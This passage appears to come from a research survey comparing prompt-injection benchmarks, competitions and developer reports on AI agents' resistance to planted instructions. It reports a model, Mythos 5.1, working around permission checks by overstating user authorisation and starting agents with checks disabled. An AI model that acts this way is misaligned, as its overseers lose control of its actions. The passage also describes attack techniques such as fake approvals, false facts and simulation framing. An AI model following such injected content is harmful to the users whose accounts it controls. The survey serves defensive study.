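Changing the user's task can change the result even when the attack stays the same. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran existing defences on many datasets using one program. The table shows attack success rates on four benchmarks. PISanitizer and PromptArmor try to remove injections from the text, and the other three try to detect them.

| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP (web pages) | SEP (general tasks) |
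|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 40% | 37% | 72% |
| PISanitizer | 7% | 7% | 38% | 3% |
| PromptArmor | 6% | 1% | 37% | 69% |
| DataSentinel | 32% | 39% | 25% | 29% |
| PromptGuard | 22% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 15% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

PromptArmor stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDyn but has no effect on those in WASP. PromptGuard stops almost all the attacks in WASP but lets through more than a quarter of those in AgentDyn. A paper that tested either defence on only one of these benchmarks could report success or failure, depending on which one it used.

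Resistance gained through training also varied with the task. Geng and colleagues tested SecAlign++, the training method behind Meta-SecAlign. The same fixed attack succeeded against it 1% of the time when the user's task was to answer questions about short passages, and 37% of the time when the task was to summarise news articles. Document length alone can't explain the difference, because the rate was 6% for summaries of government reports, which are also long.

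The results changed more when Geng and colleagues replaced planted commands with false facts. The user asks a factual question, and the attacker adds text that supports a wrong answer. On that dataset, direct commands had succeeded against SecAlign++ 5% of the time, while false facts succeeded 58% of the time. Against the undefended model, false facts succeeded 81% of the time. The added text contains no command for the model to ignore, so the test is much closer to what an agent faces when reading a fraudulent invoice.

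### Whether an attack carries over to other models and tasks

The choice of benchmark matters because an attack that works on one model or task may fail on another. The largest body of evidence on this comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios involving office tools, code and computer screens, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the agent's final message from revealing it.

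The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat a strong model will often beat weaker ones too, but developers learn little about a strong model by collecting attacks on a weak one.

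One attack template, which presents the task as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so these figures may overstate how readily attacks transfer without being adapted.

Jain and colleagues found much less carry-over when they replayed 62 successful attack sequences. The sequences worked again on the model they came from in 67.2% of trials, and on other models in 11.8%. More than half of the successes on other models came from attacks written against GPT-5.4 and replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which worked in 26 of 36 trials. Attacks written against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114 trials. The attacker had written each sequence in response to one model's answers, which may be why most of them failed on other models.

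Whether attacks carry over between tasks is a separate question. *Adaptive Adversaries* also covers AgentBeats Security Arena, a competition in which 22 teams built attackers and defenders on the same small model, gpt-oss-20b. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* sorts 1,433 winning attacks into ten clusters. Four clusters, which together contain 664 of the attacks (46%), each include wins in several scenarios. The wins in each of the other six come mostly from one scenario.

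One of the four is the claimed approval from the level 3 example, in which an attacker invents a memo or an approval code. This worked on both an agent that approves expenses and one that reorders industrial supplies. An invoice agent that learned to check such claims might well be safer in other jobs too.

Wording still mattered within a technique. About 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. So the failure of one wording is weak evidence that the next will fail, even when the technique is familiar. The 1,433 attacks all come from one model, and they are only some of the competition's wins, which Jain and colleagues count at 3,439.

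### Reading two scores for one model

The table lists models that appear in at least two of these tests. BrowseSafe++ is the collection of web injections that Chen, Zhang and colleagues revised for up to 64 attempts. In tests without tools, the model only writes an answer.

| Model | Test | Agent software | Attempts | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AgentBait | five browser agents | fixed web pages | takes the harmful action | 67.5% |
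| GPT-4o | AgentDojo, in *PIArena* | office tools | fixed attack | reaches the attacker's goal | 42% |
| GPT-4o | *PIArena*, short questions | no tools | fixed attack | does the planted task | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *PIArena*, short questions | no tools | fixed attack | does the planted task | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Litvak's emails | no tools, six prompts | fixed emails | lets phishing through | 3.1% |
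| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | public competition | office tools, code, screens | many, counted singly | does the harm and usually hides it | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | public competition | office tools, code, screens | many, counted singly | does the harm and usually hides it | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Adaptive Adversaries* | no tools | up to 15 | gives a forbidden output | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | *Adaptive Adversaries* | no tools | up to 15 | gives a forbidden output | 9.5% |
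| GPT-5.4 | *AgentPhishing* | picks from a list of actions | refined emails | misses the phishing | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | *AgentPhishing* | picks from a list of actions | refined emails | complies | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *AgentPhishing* | picks from a list of actions | refined emails | complies | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | BrowseSafe++ | agent reading web pages | up to 64 | reaches the attacker's goal | 30.7% |

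Sonnet 4.5's 31% and 1.0% were measured differently. The 1.0% comes from the competition, which divides successes by all attempts, including careless ones, and usually doesn't count an attack that the agent mentions to the user. Geng and colleagues got 31% using a fixed attack, with no requirement to hide anything. The counting rule alone can make a large difference. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%.

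The number of rounds matters just as much. In the battles that Jain and colleagues ran, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.0% in the first round and 16.8% within 15 rounds, while Opus 4.6 lost none in the first round and 7.9% within 15. Results for the same model can also differ because of its settings. Dziemian and colleagues found that the replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't.

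For these reasons, a low score on one benchmark and a high score on another don't prove that a developer trained on the first. Developers rarely disclose which attacks they use in training, so outsiders usually can't check. A gap can also appear when a model was trained on neither benchmark. Meta-SecAlign's training examples are known and come from neither AgentDojo nor DTaP, yet static attacks on a model trained on them rarely worked in AgentDojo and worked nearly half the time in DTaP. Models also rank differently on SEA in Chinese than in English, and that difference is just as hard to trace to training.

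The competition will make this harder to judge. Its organisers gave participating labs the successful attacks on their own models, and *AutoPI* notes that Anthropic and Google now replay attacks from the competition in their safety reports. If a later model resists those attacks, it may have been trained on them or on similar ones, or it may have become harder to manipulate in general. Testing it on new attacks that use the same techniques but were written after its training would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had only learned the old attacks should do worse on the new ones.

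The AgentBeats organisers could make that kind of diagnosis because they had hidden scenarios and the teams' designs. One team's attacker identified its scenario before choosing a specialised attack, and it fell at least 13 places when the scenarios changed. Another team's attacker, which used general techniques without identifying the scenario, rose at least 13 places.

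## What developers report about deployed agents

Developers know which attacks a model was trained on, and they can test it with its safeguards on or off. Outsiders usually have neither advantage. Developers choose which results to publish, but they do publish some unflattering ones, and the results cover agents that people use.

### Gemini 2.5 and the calendar tool

An assistant built on Gemini can use tools to read a user's email and calendar, where almost anyone can plant instructions by sending a message or an invitation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these injections. The team used automated attacks to find injections that made the model misuse its tools, then fine-tuned the model to carry out the user's real request despite them. According to *AutoPI*'s summary, Google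 used a broad variety of attacks because a model trained on handwritten attacks may not resist unseen ones.

The fine-tuning cut the success rate of old injection attacks from 92% to 18%. The model kept its ordinary abilities.

The training worked much less well against attackers who adapted to the new model. An adaptive attack succeeded 94.6% of the time on a calendar tool that the team had held out of training. Because that test combined a new setting with a new attack, we can't tell which of the two caused the high success rate. Across the team's attacks, the training reduced the success rate by about 47% on average.

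Meta-SecAlign showed the same gap between static and adaptive attacks, but its training used a few simple templates. Gemini still showed the gap even though its training used attacks found by search. Google has publicly warned that attackers increasingly use automated methods that adapt to the defences they face (The Hacker News, 2025).

### A technique that the general search neglected

By 2026, Google was rewarding its attack generator for new techniques, according to the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, as cited in *AutoPI*. The report also says static benchmarks soon stop being informative.

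The Gemini 3.8 Flash result comes from the same report. The share of scenarios the model survived fell from 60% to 36% when the attacker could only use fake conversation turns. The attacker had 150 attempts per scenario.

To get a sense of the size of that drop, suppose every attempt had the same independent chance *s* of success:

(1 − s)^150 = 0.60 gives s ≈ 0.34%

(1 − s)^150 = 0.36 gives s ≈ 0.68%

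Confining the attacker to this one technique did roughly as much harm as doubling its attempts to 300 would have, since 0.36 is 0.60 squared. The comparison is only rough because it assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones aren't.

The general attacker's omissions matter for training as well as testing, because training the next model on that attacker's successes would give the model too little practice against the technique that worked best.

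Human teams at Google also simulate attacks on Gemini in Workspace, its office software, and Google catalogues the attacks that they and outside researchers find. But according to *AutoPI*, the Gemini 4 report doesn't include its list of attack strategies or how many of them the search covered. So an outsider who finds a successful attack can't tell whether Gemini was trained against that strategy.

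### OpenAI's cycle for Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent mode reads pages, clicks and types much as the user would. In December 2025, OpenAI shipped a newly trained version of the agent after an internal search found a new class of successful injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process:

1. A language model trained by reinforcement learning proposes an injection.
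2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns everything the agent did, along with its reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders.
3. The attacking model revises the injection and tries again, several times, before it commits to a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, giving priority to the attacks that beat the current one.
5. The new version goes out to users, and engineers use the records of the attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions.

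In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. Other attacks steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

OpenAI had been strengthening the agent's defences since long before Atlas launched, but the new class of attacks still worked. This is evidence from a deployed product that earlier hardening didn't cover a new kind of attack. OpenAI doesn't disclose what the earlier training contained, so readers can't judge how strong that evidence is. The post also gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much the retraining helped, or whether it helped against any attacks other than those it targeted.

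OpenAI's repetition of the cycle suggests that it does not expect training on today's attacks to reliably protect against new techniques. It writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. OpenAI hopes its own search will find each new class of attack before criminals do. It has an advantage over outside attackers because its search can use the agent's hidden reasoning.

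The advantage shrinks if the search keeps finding the same kinds of attack. GPT-Red, OpenAI's later attack generator, learns by self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other. *AutoPI* reports that GPT-Red collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. OpenAI now requires the generator not to settle on one style, but it judges variety by inspection. If the generator repeats itself, months of training could show steady progress while the agent remains vulnerable to the attacks the generator has stopped trying.

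### Pasted text

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes, but it also reports that the new model is more likely than previous ones to follow malicious instructions.

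*AutoPI* reports, citing the model's card, that training against injections in tool results made early versions of the model worse at resisting injections in pasted text. An email reaches the model as a tool result if the agent opens it, but as part of the user's message if the user pastes it into the chat and asks for a summary.

So as resistance improved in one channel, it got worse in the other. Anthropic's training may have taught the model which channel to distrust more than what kind of content to distrust. The model could solve its training examples by discounting commands in tool results and giving more weight to whatever is in the user's message, since the real request is always there. This explanation is a guess, though it fits SecPO's success with text that developers had labelled as untrusted.

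The case also complicates the four levels of novelty, in which a repeated email is the easiest test. An email that Claude had seen word for word in training could still be a new attack if the user pasted it.

Later work on the model did not remove the problem entirely. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists it as one of the ways the released model differs from Opus 5. The guide recommends marking pasted text in the user's message. This restores the boundary that the model relies on in tool results, but developers have to add the marks themselves, and to do that they need to know which words the user typed and which came from somewhere else.

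Markers also have limits. *AutoPI* cites research into models' internal workings which found that models represent planted text written in a user's style as the user's own, even inside tool-result tags. People also often paste text, such as a colleague's list of corrections, because they want the model to follow its instructions, and a model that ignored every command in pasted text would fail at that task.

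### Model and safeguards

Developers usually surround the model in these products with safeguards, such as classifiers that scan incoming text and can block a response. When a developer reports only how well the whole system resists attacks, readers can't tell how much of that resistance comes from training.

Anthropic separated the two when it tested Claude for Chrome, its browser extension, in late 2025. It gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and a set of techniques it could try and combine. The figures are shares of all the attacks made on each model.

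| Model | Model only | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Choosing the best model instead of the worst cut the attack success rate from 13.8% to 8.0%. Upgrading from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 did not change the rate without safeguards. Improving the safeguards reduced the rate far more than choosing a better model did. With the improved safeguards, even the weakest model in the last column did better than Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The attacker used techniques that Anthropic already knew to be effective, so the safeguards may have worked partly because the techniques were familiar.

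Later system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, use different tests. The figures below come from two VentureBeat reports, one on the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 and the other, *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, on the May card for Opus 4.8. A dash means the comparison has no figure for that set-up.

| Model | Agent | Attempts | Model only | With safeguards |
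|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | computer use, with reasoning | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | computer use, with reasoning | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | browser, with reasoning | counted singly | 50.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | browser, with reasoning | counted singly | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | browser, with reasoning | counted singly | 5.9% | – |

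No attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the coding cases, but attacks succeeded in more than three-quarters of the computer-use cases. The model and its training were the same in both. An agent that controls a computer through screenshots sees text in forms and places that a coding agent doesn't. A single overall score for Opus 4.6 would have hidden the effect of this change in setting.

Safeguards were also more effective in some settings than in others. They stopped nearly all browser attacks on Opus 4.8, but in computer use they lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Part of the difference comes from counting repeated attempts, because a safeguard that stops most single attempts can still let at least one of 200 through.

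Results in system cards from different years are hard to compare because the tests can change. Anthropic probably made its attacker stronger between testing Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, since the rates fall with each generation within the newer test. That would explain why Opus 4.8 looks four times as vulnerable in a browser as Opus 4.5, at 31.5% against 8.0%. Developers deserve credit for making their tests harder, but the results then no longer show the trend over several years.

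The figures for Opus 5, released in July 2026, are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the Opus 5 browser agent in 129 scenarios. If that result includes safeguards, it should be compared with Opus 4.8's 0.5%, which left little room for improvement, rather than its 31.5%. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

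A zero also says less than it seems to. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the true share of vulnerable situations could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

with 95% confidence. That bound only covers attackers like the one in the test. An attacker with a technique that Anthropic's search never tried falls outside it altogether.

Anthropic's claims about its newest models are harder to interpret. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external injection benchmark. The tests left out the extra safeguards used in production but kept a feature that lets an older model, Opus 4.8, answer when a classifier blocks a request. Some of the responses behind the score may therefore come from Opus 4.8, which was trained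 differently.

According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did in Anthropic's behavioural audit. A model can therefore resist planted commands better than any of the company's earlier models and still be easier for a fraudster to persuade with a false story. SEA's results also suggested that these are separate abilities, and this evidence comes from the developer's own tests of a released model.

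OpenAI has published less about how its models handle new attacks. According to VentureBeat, the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection, and it measures robustness to known attacks on connectors, which link the model to services such as email. A good score on those attacks wouldn't show that the model can resist new ones.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of attack training. Each new Claude model differs from the last in size, general ability and much else, and any of these changes could account for a lower rate of successful attacks. Anthropic also doesn't say which injections it trained on, and developers choose the scenarios, the attacker and the number of attempts. The cards show that some released models now resist attackers who would have beaten earlier ones, which tests on small laboratory models could not have shown. They don't show how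 well these models would resist attackers using different methods.

### Attacks by outsiders

Independent tests reduce the problem of developers choosing their own tests, but they don't show how the developer trained the model. In *AutoPI*'s test of Claude Haiku 5.5, the most successful of four adaptive attackers succeeded in only 6 of the 97 AgentDojo scenarios (6.2%). When one of the four groups of tasks is excluded, the highest success rate is 10.5%.

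Adapting the attack hardly helped, since AgentDojo's fixed attack already succeeded in four cases. Meta-SecAlign, by contrast, failed in nearly every scenario once Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt. The two studies used different attackers and budgets, as *AutoPI* points out, so the comparison exaggerates the gap by an unknown amount. Still, the results suggest that trained resistance doesn't always collapse when attackers adapt.

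A less flattering explanation is that Haiku 5.5 may be resisting new attacks in a setting very similar to its training tasks. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so a developer could have trained on its tasks or close copies of them.

In July 2026, veganmosfet reported in *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* that Anthropic's released coding agent, given a harmless request to summarise a project, could be led to run untrusted code without asking the user first. The agent refused in two of ten runs, and safety classifiers triggered in four.

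Ten runs of one attack are too few to estimate a failure rate, and veganmosfet judged Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in the same setting, coding, five months earlier. The two tests used different models and attacks, but a perfect score in the developer's coding environment evidently didn't mean that coding agents were safe. Choi and colleagues also deceived released coding agents, using false data with no planted command.

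### Limits that hold when the agent is fooled

OpenAI concluded in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, the 2026 post that compares an agent to a customer-service worker, that some manipulation will succeed, so the system around the agent has to limit the damage. A company expects its staff to watch for liars, but it also caps the refunds they can give in case they miss one.

For a single attack, the expected loss is at most

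p × q × C

- p is the chance that the attack fools the agent.
- q is the chance that a person approves the action when asked. It is 1 if nobody asks.
- C is the most that the agent's permissions allow it to lose.

Training lowers p, but a new technique can raise it again without warning. If p rises from 2% to 80%, the expected loss grows fortyfold. C stays where the company set it, because the program that enforces the payment limit checks the payment and doesn't read the email that prompted it. The limit therefore applies equally to repeated, reworded and entirely new attacks.

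If the invoice agent can pay only into accounts already on file, every version of the supplier's fraudulent email fails, including the one that claims a colleague's approval. This holds even if the agent treats the email as genuine. The password request in a chat also fails if the agent has no access to passwords. But the agent can still take harmful actions that its permissions allow, such as paying an inflated invoice from a supplier on file.

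Limits on an agent's actions have to be enforced outside the model. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases in which it started other agents with the checks turned off. These and similar workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. The model was trying to finish the user's task, not to cause harm, but an attacker who had fooled it about that task could still benefit from the workaround.

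Confirmation steps affect q. The Hacker News reports that Google asks users to confirm risky actions in Gemini. OpenAI's Atlas asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. OpenAI also advises people to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and to avoid broad requests, such as asking it to handle all their email.

All of this makes an agent somewhat less convenient. *AutoPI* measured part of this loss using Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three research systems that restrict what an agent can do. It took injections that had worked on an unprotected agent and replayed each one once. Between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again, but benign utility fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. The attacks weren't adapted to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better than 8.3%. The lost utility affects every user, attacked or not.

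For the invoice agent, the drawback is that someone has to handle each honest change of bank details. A confirmation step takes less work, but a person then has to recognise fraud instead of the agent. If 49 of every 50 requests are honest, that person may soon approve every request out of habit. They may also know only what the agent tells them, and an agent that believes the fraudster will describe the payment as routine.
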